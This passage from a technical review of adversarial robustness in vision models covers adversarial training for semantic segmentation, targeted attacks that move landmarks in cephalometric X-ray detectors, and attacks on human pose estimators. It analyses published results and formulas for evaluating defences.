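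Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy exists in segmentation too, and that weak attacks and unsuitable measures had hidden it. This is convincing for the half-and-half models, which had good clean scores and no robustness. It is less clear for PIR-AT, because at 4/255 the model loses less than one point of clean accuracy and keeps 88.6% of pixels correct under every attack ensemble that Croce and Matyasko's groups tried. However, those ensembles all rely on gradients, so testing with a strong gradient-free attack would make the result more certain.

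The claim that PIR-AT produces robust segmentation models with a fraction of the usual training compute holds for pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU. At 8/255, however, the model misclassifies nearly half of the foreground pixels and may miss a small object entirely, so its 71.7% pixel accuracy is not the share of objects it still finds.

### EroSeg-AT

A newer proposal, EroSeg-AT (January 2026), returns to the search for a better training attack. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* argues that earlier attacks pay too little attention to how confident the model is at each pixel. Its attack, EroSeg, begins with correctly labelled pixels of low confidence, such as those near an object's edge. It then includes more confident pixels step by step, so that errors spread inwards and the surrounding context can no longer correct them. At step t, the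 upper limit on confidence is

$$\tau_t=1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

With the published settings (τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8), the limit is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. EroSeg also weights foreground pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3.

TsallisPGD works in the opposite order, and neither paper compares the two attacks. The EroSeg paper supports its approach by showing that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 has little effect. But the cross-entropy gradient of such pixels is almost zero, so the small effect may be due to a weakness of the loss rather than the stability of the pixels.

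The researchers trained DeepLabV3 and PSPNet on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with five training attacks. One of them, RP-PGD (2025), concentrates on regions and object boundaries. The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC after training with seven attack steps. The test attacks were CW, an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, and PGD with 10 or 20 steps, all with a budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
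|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.23% | 12.91% | 8.60% | 5.50% |
| PGD | 65.84% | 52.63% | 38.01% | 25.13% |
| SegPGD | 67.94% | 52.26% | 36.86% | 24.55% |
| CosPGD | 66.07% | 51.57% | 37.22% | 25.08% |
| RP-PGD | 69.28% | 52.77% | 39.06% | 26.01% |
| EroSeg | 71.49% | 54.62% | 39.88% | 26.59% |

EroSeg-AT has the highest score under attack in every setting the paper reports, but the margins are small. The paper gives an average of 34.00% for seven-step EroSeg-AT across both networks, both datasets and all three test attacks, compared with 31.53% for existing methods, which matches the average of the four other training attacks. The lead over RP-PGD, the best of those four, is about 1.3 points with seven-step training and 1.1 with three-step training. The improvement on clean images is larger in some cases, such as the 5.65 points between EroSeg and PGD in the table.

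None of these tests is comparable in strength to SEA or the set of ten attacks. Twenty steps of PGD left the undefended DeepLabV3 with an mIoU of 5.50%, while stronger attacks reduce such models to zero. The EroSeg-AT model lost 13 points, a third of its score, when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, and there is no reason to expect the decline to stop at 20. DDC-AT looked just as good when it reported 33.8% after six steps.

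EroSeg-AT's training objective is another reason for caution, because it adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, much as DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT do. It may balance the two losses differently, and the better training attack may help. But the earlier half-and-half models failed completely, so EroSeg-AT's robustness remains unproven until someone tests it against a strong ensemble of attacks.

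### Denoising, detection and extra tasks

Other defences try to avoid the extra computation of adversarial training, for example by cleaning the image before passing it to an ordinary model. Croce and colleagues mention two such defences for segmentation, which remove perturbations with an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct clean images) or a Wiener filter (a classical noise-reduction method). Their inventors tested them only with limited attacks, and similar defences in image classification have failed under stronger evaluations. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it when optimising the perturbation. This removed most of the benefit of the JPEG compression and blurring that Arnab and colleagues tested. A denoising defence should at least be tested against this kind of adapted attack before anyone relies on it.

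Detection methods accept that the model may fail and try to raise an alarm. Halmosi and colleagues describe one method that checks whether a network's outputs for several tasks agree with one another, for instance whether the depth map fits the segmentation map. Another compares the outputs of several models, including one that trains specifically to differ from another. If D is the detector's suspicion score and μ a weight, the attacker can respond with

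$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\mu D(x+\delta)$$

which rewards wrong maps that look consistent. Halmosi and colleagues consider detection useful in practice but not a hard defence, because one perturbation can mislead several tasks or models at once. The inventors of these methods acknowledge this too. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector may still trigger it, so detection can at least make an attack more difficult.

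Multi-task defences train a network on segmentation alongside other tasks, such as depth estimation, in the hope that the shared features become more robust. The argument that gradients cancel out over many outputs is weak here, because an attacker who only wants to corrupt the segmentation map can ignore the other tasks. Xu and colleagues compared DDC-AT with a multi-task defence and a teacher-student defence, but one of their three test attacks had only two steps. *SegPGD* notes that a strong attack completely fooled a multi-task model. Halmosi and colleagues still call the approach promising, but point out that nobody knows how many tasks it needs or whether the benefit extends to other tasks and datasets.

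## How can an attacker move a predicted landmark?

A landmark detector usually computes a heatmap and then reduces it to a pair of coordinates. The same disturbance in the heatmap may leave the landmark in place, shift it slightly or move it across the image, depending on the rule used for that reduction. The rule also determines which loss an attacker can use, because only some rules pass a gradient back to the image.

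### Three ways to obtain a coordinate

With direct regression, there is no heatmap, and the network's last layer outputs the coordinates. The other two methods start from a heatmap with a value h_p at each position p. One takes the position of the highest value, and the other takes the average of all positions, weighted by their values:

$$\hat p_{\text{peak}}=\arg\max_p h_p,\qquad \hat p_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_p p\,h_p}{\sum_p h_p}$$

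Take a heatmap with a single dimension. It has the value 0.9 at position 10, where the landmark really is, 0.2 at position 80, and zero everywhere else. The peak rule gives 10. The average gives (0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 80)/1.1, or 22.7. Now suppose that an attack raises the value at position 80:

| Value at position 80 | Peak rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 35.0 |
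| 0.89 | 10 | 44.8 |
| 0.91 | 80 | 45.2 |

With the peak rule, the predicted landmark stays in place during the attack until the second value exceeds the first, then jumps 70 positions. With the average, it moves smoothly and reaches position 45 when the two values are equal, even though the heatmap is zero there.

This plain average is a centre of mass, one of four decoding rules compared in *On Coordinate Decoding for Keypoint Estimation Tasks* (2021). Most detectors that use an average first pass the heatmap through a softmax, as Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation*, describe:

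$$\hat p=\sum_p p\,\tilde h_p,\qquad \tilde h_p=\frac{e^{\beta h_p}}{\sum_q e^{\beta h_q}}$$

The softmax gives some weight even to positions where the heatmap is zero, which pulls the average toward the middle of the line. If the line in the example has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, the landmark is at 49 with β = 1, almost the exact middle, and at 10.5 with β = 10. Gu and colleagues call this pull a bias and found that networks learn to compensate for it by putting extremely large values on a few pixels around the landmark. The average of a trained network therefore probably behaves more like the peak rule than the example suggests.

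### Which loss should the attacker use?

Direct regression is the simplest case for an attacker. The network outputs the coordinates themselves, so the attacker can use the distance between the predicted and desired points as the loss and follow its gradient.

With the peak rule, an attacker can't use the gradient of the predicted position, because a tiny change to the heatmap almost never changes which position is highest and the gradient is therefore zero. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2017) describe this as a drawback for training in *Integral Human Pose Regression*, and an attacker has the same problem. The attack has to target the heatmap instead, for example by raising the value at the false position relative to the true one, or by pushing the whole map towards a false heatmap that peaks at that position.

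A weighted average does have a gradient. For the softmax version, the effect of a heatmap value on the predicted position is

$$\frac{\partial\hat p}{\partial h_p}=\beta\,\tilde h_p\,(p-\hat p)$$

Raising the heatmap value at a position has a large effect on the prediction if the position is far from the current prediction and already has a lot of weight. An attack can therefore stall if the false position starts with little weight. In the example with the plain average, raising the value at position 80 by 0.01 moves the prediction by about half a position. With a softmax and β = 10, position 80 has less than a thousandth of the weight, and the same change moves the prediction by only 0.006. This makes the distance to the target a poor loss at the start of an attack on a confident network, for much the same reason that cross-entropy fails on a very confident classifier. A loss on the heatmap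 avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the false position's starting weight.

In terms of the heatmap, averaging is more vulnerable to small errors and the peak rule to large, precisely aimed ones. A false value of only 0.07 at position 80 is enough to shift the plain average from 10 to 15, but it doesn't change the peak rule's prediction. To bring the average to 75, the false value has to be 13 times the true one, so the attacker must almost erase the real bump. Under the peak rule, a false value of 0.56 against a true one of 0.55 moves the landmark all the way to position 80. How large an image perturbation each attack requires depends on the network.

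The spread and shape of the heatmap also don't affect a loss on the coordinates as long as the map's average position stays the same, as *3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Marginal Heatmaps* (2018) points out for training. An attack using such a loss might therefore produce a map with two peaks, which a simple check could flag. Making the model output a complete false heatmap is harder, but the result looks like a normal output.

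### Moving some landmarks and holding the rest

Yao and colleagues imposed complete maps. They attacked the X-ray detector described at the beginning, a U-Net (an encoder and decoder joined by skip connections). In this detector, every pixel with a heatmap value of at least 0.6 votes on a landmark's position, and the position with the most votes becomes the prediction. Each vote comes from two offset maps, which give the pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the landmark, divided by σ = 40 pixels. For example, a pixel 20 pixels to the right of the landmark should have a horizontal offset of 0.5.

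With voting, the prediction jumps as it does under the peak rule, but a single high heatmap value isn't enough to cause the jump. The attacker has to create a region with many high values whose offsets point to the same false position, and shrink the real region until the false position gets more votes. For a small shift, changing the offsets in the real region may be enough.

The attacker divides the landmarks into a set T to move and a set S to hold still. Ideally, the attack would solve

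$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{t\in T}\|g_t(x+\delta)-q_t\|_2+\sum_{s\in S}\|g_s(x+\delta)-g_s(x)\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where g_j is the predicted position of landmark j and q_t is the destination chosen for landmark t. Since votes have no useful gradient, Yao and colleagues replace each distance with the loss that trained the network. It combines cross-entropy on the heatmap with the absolute error of the offsets. For the landmarks in T, the reference maps are false ones drawn around the destination. For those in S, they are the network's own maps for the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need a doctor's annotations.

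The attack then takes targeted gradient steps from the original image, like PGD without a random start. Yao and colleagues found a weakness in the plain version. Some landmarks reach their destinations quickly while others barely move, and moving one can disturb another. Their adaptive targeted iterative FGSM (ATI-FGSM) therefore gives each landmark a new weight at every step:

$$L_{\text{ada}}=\sum_{j}\alpha_j L_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{L_j}{\text{mean of all } L_j}$$

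Suppose three landmarks have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth, which is lagging behind, has a loss of 1.4. The mean is 0.5, so the first three get a weight of 0.4 and the fourth a weight of 2.8. If the attack treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, that gradient is

$$\sum_j\alpha_j\nabla L_j=\frac{1}{\text{mean}}\;\nabla\sum_j\tfrac12L_j^2$$

The sign function discards the positive factor multiplying the gradient, so the adaptive attack is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared losses. A landmark that has reached its target regains weight if it starts to drift, because its loss rises again.

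ATI-FGSM gives more weight to landmarks with a high loss, which haven't yet reached their destination or have moved when they should have stayed in place. Untargeted segmentation attacks instead give less weight to pixels with a high loss, because those are already misclassified. If a landmark can't reach its destination, it keeps the highest weight in ATI-FGSM and reduces the influence of the others. ALMA prox drops its hardest pixels to avoid this problem, but ATI-FGSM has no way to drop a landmark.

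### How well the attack worked

Yao and colleagues made 500 attempts, two on each of the 250 test radiographs. In each attempt, they picked a random number of the 19 landmarks and gave each a random destination within a square covering about half of the image. After the first step, the chosen landmarks were still 71.6 mm from their destinations on average.

With ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 256 (about 8/255) and 300 steps, the attack moved 82.2% of the chosen landmarks to within 4 mm of their destinations. Of the landmarks that were supposed to stay still, 92.8% remained within 4 mm of their original positions. Without the adaptive weights, the share of chosen landmarks that reached their destinations fell to 72%.

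The side effects are smaller than the 92.8% suggests. Yao and colleagues don't say what this figure is measured against, but it seems to be the doctors' annotations and not the network's prediction for the clean image. On clean images from both test sets together, the network places 95.9% of landmarks within 4 mm of the annotations, and this share is the same after one step of the attack. The attack therefore dislodged only about 3% of the landmarks it was meant to hold.

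The next table gives the results after 300 steps at each budget.

| Budget ε (scale of 0 to 256) | Chosen landmarks within 4 mm of destination | Mean distance to destination | Median distance to destination | Other landmarks within 4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 71.1 mm | 72.2 mm | 95.4% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 65.0 mm | 65.1 mm | 95.1% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 43.3 mm | 34.1 mm | 94.3% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 22.7 mm | 0.5 mm | 93.1% |
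| 8 | 82.2% | 12.3 mm | 0.42 mm | 92.8% |
| 16 | 87.3% | 9.0 mm | 0.42 mm | 92.9% |
| 32 | 88.2% | 7.9 mm | 0.42 mm | 92.1% |

Increasing the budget beyond 16 hardly helps, so something else must stop the last 12% of landmarks from reaching their targets. Running the attack for more steps does help. At a budget of 8, 31.1% of landmarks reached their targets after 20 steps, 68.2% after 100 and 87.3% after 1,000, when the share was still rising slowly. A budget of 16 gave the same 87.3% after 300 steps.

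The low success rates at small budgets may be partly due to the step size. Yao and colleagues set it to 0.05 and scale their images to values between −1 and 1, which would make each step 6.4 on the table's scale. At a budget of 2 or less, a step that large moves every pixel value to one edge of its permitted range, so the attack can't make finer adjustments. If 0.05 were instead on the table's scale, the perturbation could be no larger than 1 after 20 steps. But by then 31.1% of the landmarks had already reached their targets, compared with 9.7% in the full run with a budget of 1. The larger step is therefore more likely, and an attack with a better step size would probably do more damage at small budgets.

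### Why the mean is 12.3 mm and the median 0.42 mm

Landmarks mostly either reach their targets or fail completely. At a budget of 8, more than four fifths reach them, so the median distance from the target, 0.42 mm, describes a successful move. That distance is one diagonal pixel in the reduced image, where each pixel is 0.3 mm wide. It is smaller than the detector's own median error, which is 1.08 mm on the landmarks that stay in place.

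The mean distance depends mostly on the landmarks that didn't reach their destinations. If those that arrived are 0.5 mm off on average, they contribute only 0.4 mm to the mean of 12.3 mm. The remaining 17.8% must then be about 67 mm from their destinations, nearly as far as at the start. The same calculation for the other budgets gives about 63 to 72 mm. A larger budget makes more landmarks jump, but it doesn't bring the rest noticeably closer. This is expected from a decoding rule based on votes, because until the false region has enough votes to win, the predicted coordinates look the same as they would without an attack.

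A few of the landmarks that should have stayed still also moved far. For all the landmarks meant to stay still, the median error hardly changed at any budget, but the mean error was 5.31 mm at a budget of 8. By the same reasoning, the 7.2% outside the tolerance were off by nearly 6 cm on average. Such errors would reveal the attack to anyone who looks at the result.

### Why crowded landmarks are harder to move apart

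Several of the 19 landmarks lie close together on the chin and around the nose. Yao and colleagues measured each landmark's isolation by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours, and found that isolated landmarks ended up closer to their destinations than crowded ones. They regard the coupling between nearby landmarks as the main reason moves fail.

A likely reason is that the network recognises neighbouring landmarks from much the same image features. To move landmark A and hold its neighbour B, the perturbation must change A's heatmap without changing B's. Suppose that the gradients of the two heatmap values have the same length g and that the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. The part of A's gradient that leaves B alone has the length

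$$g\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

An attacker who wants to move landmark A without moving landmark B can use all of A's gradient if the two landmarks' gradients are orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.9, only 44% of A's gradient remains usable, and for small changes the same effect requires a perturbation with about 2.3 times the ℓ₂ length. Sending A and B to distant destinations creates a similar conflict, because a perturbation that moves the prediction for A to a new place may move the prediction for B there too.

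Yao and colleagues suggest that coupling could help a defence. A defender could check whether neighbouring landmarks still have a plausible arrangement. But an attacker can choose an isolated landmark or move a whole cluster in the same direction, and coupling might make moving a cluster easier. Coupling also doesn't stop an attacker with enough time from rearranging most of the landmarks. In a demonstration with 3,000 steps, which took ten minutes for one image, Yao and colleagues moved most of the 19 landmarks into positions that spelled "MICCAI", the name of the conference where they presented the paper.

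### Small shifts matter more than large ones

Random moves of 7 cm are a good test of how well an attacker can control a landmark, but any orthodontist would reject the result. A realistic attacker would move a point just far enough to change a measurement. *Tracing Like a Clinician* (2026) gives 2 mm as the clinical threshold for these landmarks and puts the variability between human observers at about 0.9 to 1.4 mm. A shift of 3 or 4 mm would therefore matter clinically but could pass for an ordinary mistake. The same paper's baseline detector misses the B point, on the lower jaw, by 5.70 mm without any attack.

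The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. Orthodontists judge how far one jaw is in front of the other using the ANB angle, which is measured at the bridge of the nose between point A on the upper jaw and point B on the lower jaw. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Orthodontics*, this angle tolerates large vertical errors in A and B, but not horizontal ones. If B lies 100 mm below the bridge of the nose, moving it 4 mm horizontally changes the angle by 2.3°, while moving it 4 mm vertically has almost no effect. The mean radial error is the same in both cases. A better test of a medical detector would aim the attack at the angle and report the change in degrees.

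Yao and colleagues didn't test such small, directed shifts. These shifts are probably easier to produce than the random moves, since 4 mm is only 13 pixels of the reduced image and the real voting region has a radius of about 40 pixels. Most of the same pixels could still vote, and the attacker would only have to change their offsets by a third of a unit.

The experiment also covers only one architecture, which had no adversarial training, and the attacker knows all of its weights. Yao and colleagues conclude that heatmap regression in general is very vulnerable, but a network with a different decoding rule may respond differently. They add the perturbation after shrinking the image to 800 by 640 pixels. An attacker who tampers with the original radiograph, which is about three times as wide and tall, would have to include the resizing step in the attack.

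### Does adversarial training help?

Few researchers have followed up on this attack for medical landmarks. The clearest follow-up is *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs* (Ma and Liang, 2022), which trains the same kind of network on attacked radiographs. It weights the losses on clean and attacked images equally, as DDC-AT does in segmentation. The paper compares a fixed perturbation budget for all images with AMAT, a method that gives each training image its own budget.

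AMAT starts every image with a small perturbation budget. After each training attack, it compares the three parts of the loss (one for the heatmap and two for the offsets) with limits set two standard deviations above their averages on clean images. If all three are below their limits, the budget grows by one step. Otherwise the new budget is the average of the old one and the actual size of the perturbation. Easy images therefore get stronger attacks, and difficult images don't disrupt training with more noise than the network can handle.

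Ma and Liang measure perturbations by their ℓ₂ length and test budgets up to 2. Spread evenly over an image of 200 by 160 pixels, a budget of 2 changes each pixel by about 0.011, or roughly 1.4 grey levels out of 256 if the values run from −1 to 1. The table shows the mean radial error on 100 test images after 100 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
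| Ordinary, original loss | 1.55 mm | 4.35 mm | 14.30 mm | 38.87 mm |
| Ordinary, Dice loss for the heatmap | 1.62 mm | 3.38 mm | 8.29 mm | 32.82 mm |
| Fixed training budget of 1 | 1.81 mm | 1.95 mm | 2.06 mm | 2.46 mm |
| Fixed training budget of 5 | 2.18 mm | 2.26 mm | 2.34 mm | 2.54 mm |
| AMAT | 1.77 mm | 1.89 mm | 2.04 mm | 2.42 mm |

The Dice loss measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct region, and Ma and Liang used it for all the adversarially trained versions. The Dice loss alone offers little protection, whereas adversarial training reduces the error at the largest budget from 32.8 mm to about 2.4 mm. Adversarial training takes roughly four times as long, and AMAT increases the error on clean images by 0.15 mm. AMAT's mean error rises by 0.64 mm between clean images and the largest budget, so even if jumps of 60 mm caused the whole increase, only about 1% of the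 landmarks can have jumped that far.

AMAT beats a fixed training budget of 1 by only about 0.04 mm. The test also stops at a budget of 2, so it leaves out the larger attacks that a model trained at a budget of 5 is trained to resist.

It is harder to tell whether the robustness is real, because segmentation models trained on the same equal mix looked robust under PGD and then failed almost completely under stronger attacks. More encouragingly, replacing a 10-step attack with a 100-step attack raised AMAT's error at the largest budget only from 2.39 to 2.42 mm, compared with 21.3 to 32.8 mm for the ordinary Dice model. However, the paper describes no targeted attack, and PGD normally maximises the training loss, which doesn't necessarily move the landmark. For example, an attack can raise the heatmap loss by lowering all the values around a landmark from 0.9 to 0.7, but every pixel will still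 vote for the correct position. A convincing test would run ATI-FGSM against the trained model, with small and large moves and with more than one loss.

### Newer detectors

Other evidence is scarce. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers ATI-FGSM, and a later version counts publications up to September 2024. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) describes attacks on medical segmentation as comparatively underexplored. There is far less work on medical landmarks. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) presents a newer keypoint attack, but on the human body in ordinary images.

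Medical landmark systems often work in two stages, according to *landmarker* (2025), a software toolkit for medical landmarks. If the second stage only searches near the first estimate, an attacker who wants to move a landmark far has to mislead both stages. *Rethinking Medical Landmark Localization with Prototype Learning-based Progressive Offset Correction* (2026) trains a network that corrects each position step by step, with one loss on the heatmap and another on the coordinates after every correction. An attacker could use the coordinate loss directly. The network also learns a reliability score that should fall as the position error grows, which might expose an attack unless the attacker also optimises the perturbation to keep the score high.

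In this literature, "robust" often does not mean resistant to attacks. *CephRes-MHNet* (Jaheen, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) presents an "accurate and robust" detector with a mean radial error of 1.23 mm and 85.5% of landmarks within 2 mm on a dataset of 1,000 radiographs. The network that Yao and colleagues attacked was almost exactly as accurate on its own first test set, yet they could move its predicted landmarks almost anywhere they chose.

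## How robust are face landmark and body pose detectors?

Research on face landmarks uses "robust" in two senses. It usually means that a detector copes with difficult photographs, such as a blurred face, a hand over the mouth or a head turned far to one side. Less often, it means that the detector resists a perturbation optimised against it. If e(x) is the detector's error on image x, a low value of the first expression below is robustness in the first sense, and a low value of the second is robustness in the second:

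$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{hard images}}\left[e(x)\right]\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}e(x+\delta)\right]$$

A detector can perform well on average over existing images and still fail completely when tested on the worst version of each image within a perturbation budget.

Robustness in the first sense has well-organised benchmarks. The WFLW dataset has 10,000 faces with 98 landmarks each, with separate results for unusual poses, expressions, lighting, make-up, occlusion and blur. Papers report the normalised mean error (NME) and the failure rate, which is the share of images with an NME of 10% or more. Khabarlak and Koriashkina, whose survey covers methods up to 2021, found pose, occlusion and blur the hardest conditions. The best heatmap detector had an NME of 3.72% on WFLW, compared with 4.21% for the best direct regression method, but the two types were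 almost equal on 300W. In a section on adversarial attacks, Khabarlak and Koriashkina argue that attacks on classifiers also apply to landmark detectors, but they give no measurements.

### Which pose networks held up best?

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest comparison of architectures under attack. It tested six body pose detectors, mainly on the MPII dataset. Pose estimation locates joints such as knees and wrists, using the same heatmap and regression methods as face landmark detection. The Houdini attack had already been tried on a pose network in 2017.

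They measured accuracy with PCKh, the share of visible joints that the network places within half a head size of the reference position. They divided each network's score under attack by its score on clean images, because the networks differ in clean accuracy. The table shows the share of clean PCKh that remained after ten untargeted attack steps at 8/255.

| Network | Output | Clean PCKh kept |
|---|---|---|
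| DeepPose | Coordinates | 6.8% |
| Stacked hourglass, 2 stages | Heatmaps | 15.6% |
| ResNet with heatmaps, no pretraining | Heatmaps | 17.3% |
| Stacked hourglass, 8 stages | Heatmaps | 18.5% |
| DLCM | Heatmaps, with a learned model of body structure | 21.6% |

A stacked hourglass repeats the same encoder and decoder several times, and each stage refines the previous stage's heatmaps. The ResNet with heatmaps is the fairest comparison with DeepPose because Shah and colleagues gave both the same kind of backbone. However, DeepPose had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet. When they also pretrained the ResNet with heatmaps, it came close to DLCM.

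Shah and colleagues concluded that heatmap methods are considerably more robust than direct regression and that modelling the structure of the body also helps. They also judged pose networks more robust than segmentation networks, partly because they believed that about ten steps are enough to break a segmentation model completely. But at the same budget, the ten-step attack by Arnab and colleagues left DeepLab v2 with 21.5% of its clean IoU, and DLCM kept almost exactly the same share of its clean PCKh. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that PCKh is more forgiving than IoU.

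### Would the ranking survive a stronger attack?

The pose networks probably don't differ much in robustness at a budget of 8/255. When Shah and colleagues used 100 attack steps instead of ten, every network kept less than 5% of its PCKh, too little to be usable. The gap between DeepPose and DLCM shrank from 15 points to less than five. The ten-step comparison therefore mostly measures how quickly an attack succeeds. A real difference might remain at smaller budgets, where the networks don't all fail.

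Part of the heatmap networks' advantage may also come from the attacker's choice of loss, as happened with summed cross-entropy in segmentation. Shah and colleagues suggest that raising a regression network's loss directly increases the distance between predicted and true joints, while a heatmap loss is less closely tied to that distance. A fair test would use a loss that lowers the heatmap's true peak relative to a false one.

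Their other explanation is that a heatmap can only place a joint inside the image, while a regression network can output any coordinates. This would limit the average distance between predicted and true joints, but not the loss in PCKh, because a joint counts as wrong once it is more than half a head size from its true position.

Targeted attacks reverse part of the ranking. Shah and colleagues chose a false pose from other images and measured how many joints reached it. A 20-step attack on only the last stage's output moved 66.3% of joints to their targets on the two-stage hourglass and 60.5% on the eight-stage one. Attacking the output of every stage raised these shares to 80.5% and 73.0%. Under this second attack, the two-stage hourglass did worse than DeepPose, which had looked the weakest in the untargeted test. Attacking only the final output can therefore make a network with several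 stages look much more robust than it is.

The evidence that modelling the body's structure helps is also inconsistent. DLCM scored higher overall than the eight-stage hourglass in the untargeted test, but the hourglass kept more of its accuracy on seven of the eight joint types and was practically equal on the eighth, the neck. Either the overall and per-joint results come from different attack settings, or one of them is wrong.

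### Which joints move most easily?

The next table shows the results for each joint, averaged over the six networks. A low value in the second column or a high value in the third means the joint is vulnerable.

| Joint | Clean PCKh kept, untargeted attack | Joints that reached the target, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 3.1% | 82.0% |
| Ankle | 4.8% | 56.0% |
| Knee | 5.5% | 63.6% |
| Wrist | 12.2% | 51.5% |
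| Elbow | 12.8% | 62.1% |
| Shoulder | 20.0% | 68.9% |
| Head | 23.6% | 52.0% |
| Neck | 35.4% | 69.4% |

Shah and colleagues call the hips and legs the most vulnerable joints and the head and neck the most robust, which describes the untargeted attack well. In the targeted attack, however, the neck was the second easiest joint to move to a chosen place, and the ankle was one of the hardest.

They suggest that the head and neck resist attack because the networks train on cropped images in which the head is usually in a similar position. This could explain both columns, since an untargeted attack has to push the neck out of its usual area, while a target taken from another real pose probably lies within it. If so, the neck's advantage comes from how the photographs are framed and might disappear with different framing.

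### Two peaks in one heatmap

Targeted attacks often left two peaks in a joint's heatmap, one at the true position and a slightly higher one at the target. This is enough to move the predicted joint to the target, because the prediction is the heatmap's highest point.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the shape of a heatmap could reveal an attack. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each heatmap was from an ideal single bump. For the eight-stage hourglass, the average divergence was 0.00064 on clean images, 0.00090 after untargeted attacks and 0.00102 after targeted ones. They considered these differences too small to detect attacks reliably.

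That is a reasonable conclusion for this measure, but an average can't show how well a detector would tell individual attacked images from clean ones. Counting peaks directly might work better on the targeted attacks. It would not help against untargeted attacks that leave a single, normal-looking peak in the wrong place, and an attacker who knew about the check could add a penalty for the second peak.

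### Perturbations that work on any person

A universal perturbation at 16/255 reduced PCKh on new images to an average of 9.9% of its clean value, almost as low as with a separate ten-step attack on each image. Using a tenth of the training images, about 2,500, the attacker could reduce it to 18% of the clean value. When scaled to the full colour range, the perturbations for heatmap networks show limbs, heads and shoulders scattered over the whole image. These networks often predicted similar false poses for different people, although the attack did not target any particular pose. The perturbation for DeepPose shows no visible body parts.

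These perturbations transferred best between related networks. Under the pattern made for the eight-stage hourglass, DLCM kept 47% of its PCKh and an hourglass with attention kept 42%, while DeepPose kept 74%. The only pattern from another network that badly damaged DeepPose was made for a network that predicts joints one after another, and it left DeepPose with 42%. Shah and colleagues had built both networks on a ResNet-34 backbone, so a shared backbone may matter here as it does in segmentation. But DeepPose's pattern transferred poorly to the sequential network, which kept 75%.

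Perturbations with a budget of 16/255 are often visible when the attacked image is next to the clean one. Shah and colleagues showed 36 people such pairs side by side and estimated from their ratings that a random viewer would notice a difference 17% of the time at 4/255, 48% at 8/255 and 78% at 16/255.

After being flipped left to right, a perturbation made for one image left pose detectors with 70 to 75% of their PCKh instead of 5 to 10%, but universal patterns worked as well as before. Mirroring the input would give a system little protection from an attacker who knows about it, since the attacker can optimise for the mirrored image.

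### Inventing people

Systems for images with several people can also get the number of people wrong. A top-down system first uses an object detector to put a box around each person and then locates the joints within each box. A bottom-up system finds all the joints in the image and groups them into bodies.

Shah and colleagues attacked one bottom-up and one top-down pose detector on 1,000 images from the COCO dataset. After a ten-step attack with a perturbation size of 8/255, the bottom-up system kept 0.65% of its clean average precision and the top-down system kept 6.95%. The number of people predicted per image rose from two to about 119 for the bottom-up system and from 6.6 to 12.3 for the top-down system.

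This doesn't establish that top-down systems are more robust. The attack targeted only their object detector, because the cropping step between the detector and the pose estimator blocks the gradient. An attack on both parts would do at least as much damage.

### The newest pose attack needs only the predicted joints

*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (September 2026) doesn't need gradients at all, so cropping is no obstacle. The attacker sees only the predicted joints and compares them with the prediction for the clean video frame, using object keypoint similarity (OKS):

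$$\mathrm{OKS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2s^2\kappa_i^2}\right)$$

Here M is the number of visible joints, dᵢ the distance between the two positions of joint i, s the size of the person and κᵢ a tolerance for that joint. Identical poses score 1, and a joint that has moved by sκᵢ contributes 0.61.

The attack starts from strong random noise that already disturbs the pose. In each of 15 rounds, it tries 30 random changes that leave the noise equally strong, selects the one with the lowest OKS and then slightly adjusts the noise's strength. It uses the result as the starting point for the next frame. It makes at most 902 queries per frame.

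An attack on four pose estimators, tested on sports videos from the Penn Action dataset, lowered their mean object keypoint similarity (OKS) to the annotated poses by 0.08 to 0.15. For a ResNet-50 model, mean OKS fell from 0.74 to 0.60. Random noise with the same budget and number of queries lowered it to 0.69, so about a third of the drop did not require a careful search.

The researchers then gave the false poses to a network that recognises actions:

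| Pose estimator | Accuracy on clean video | With random noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

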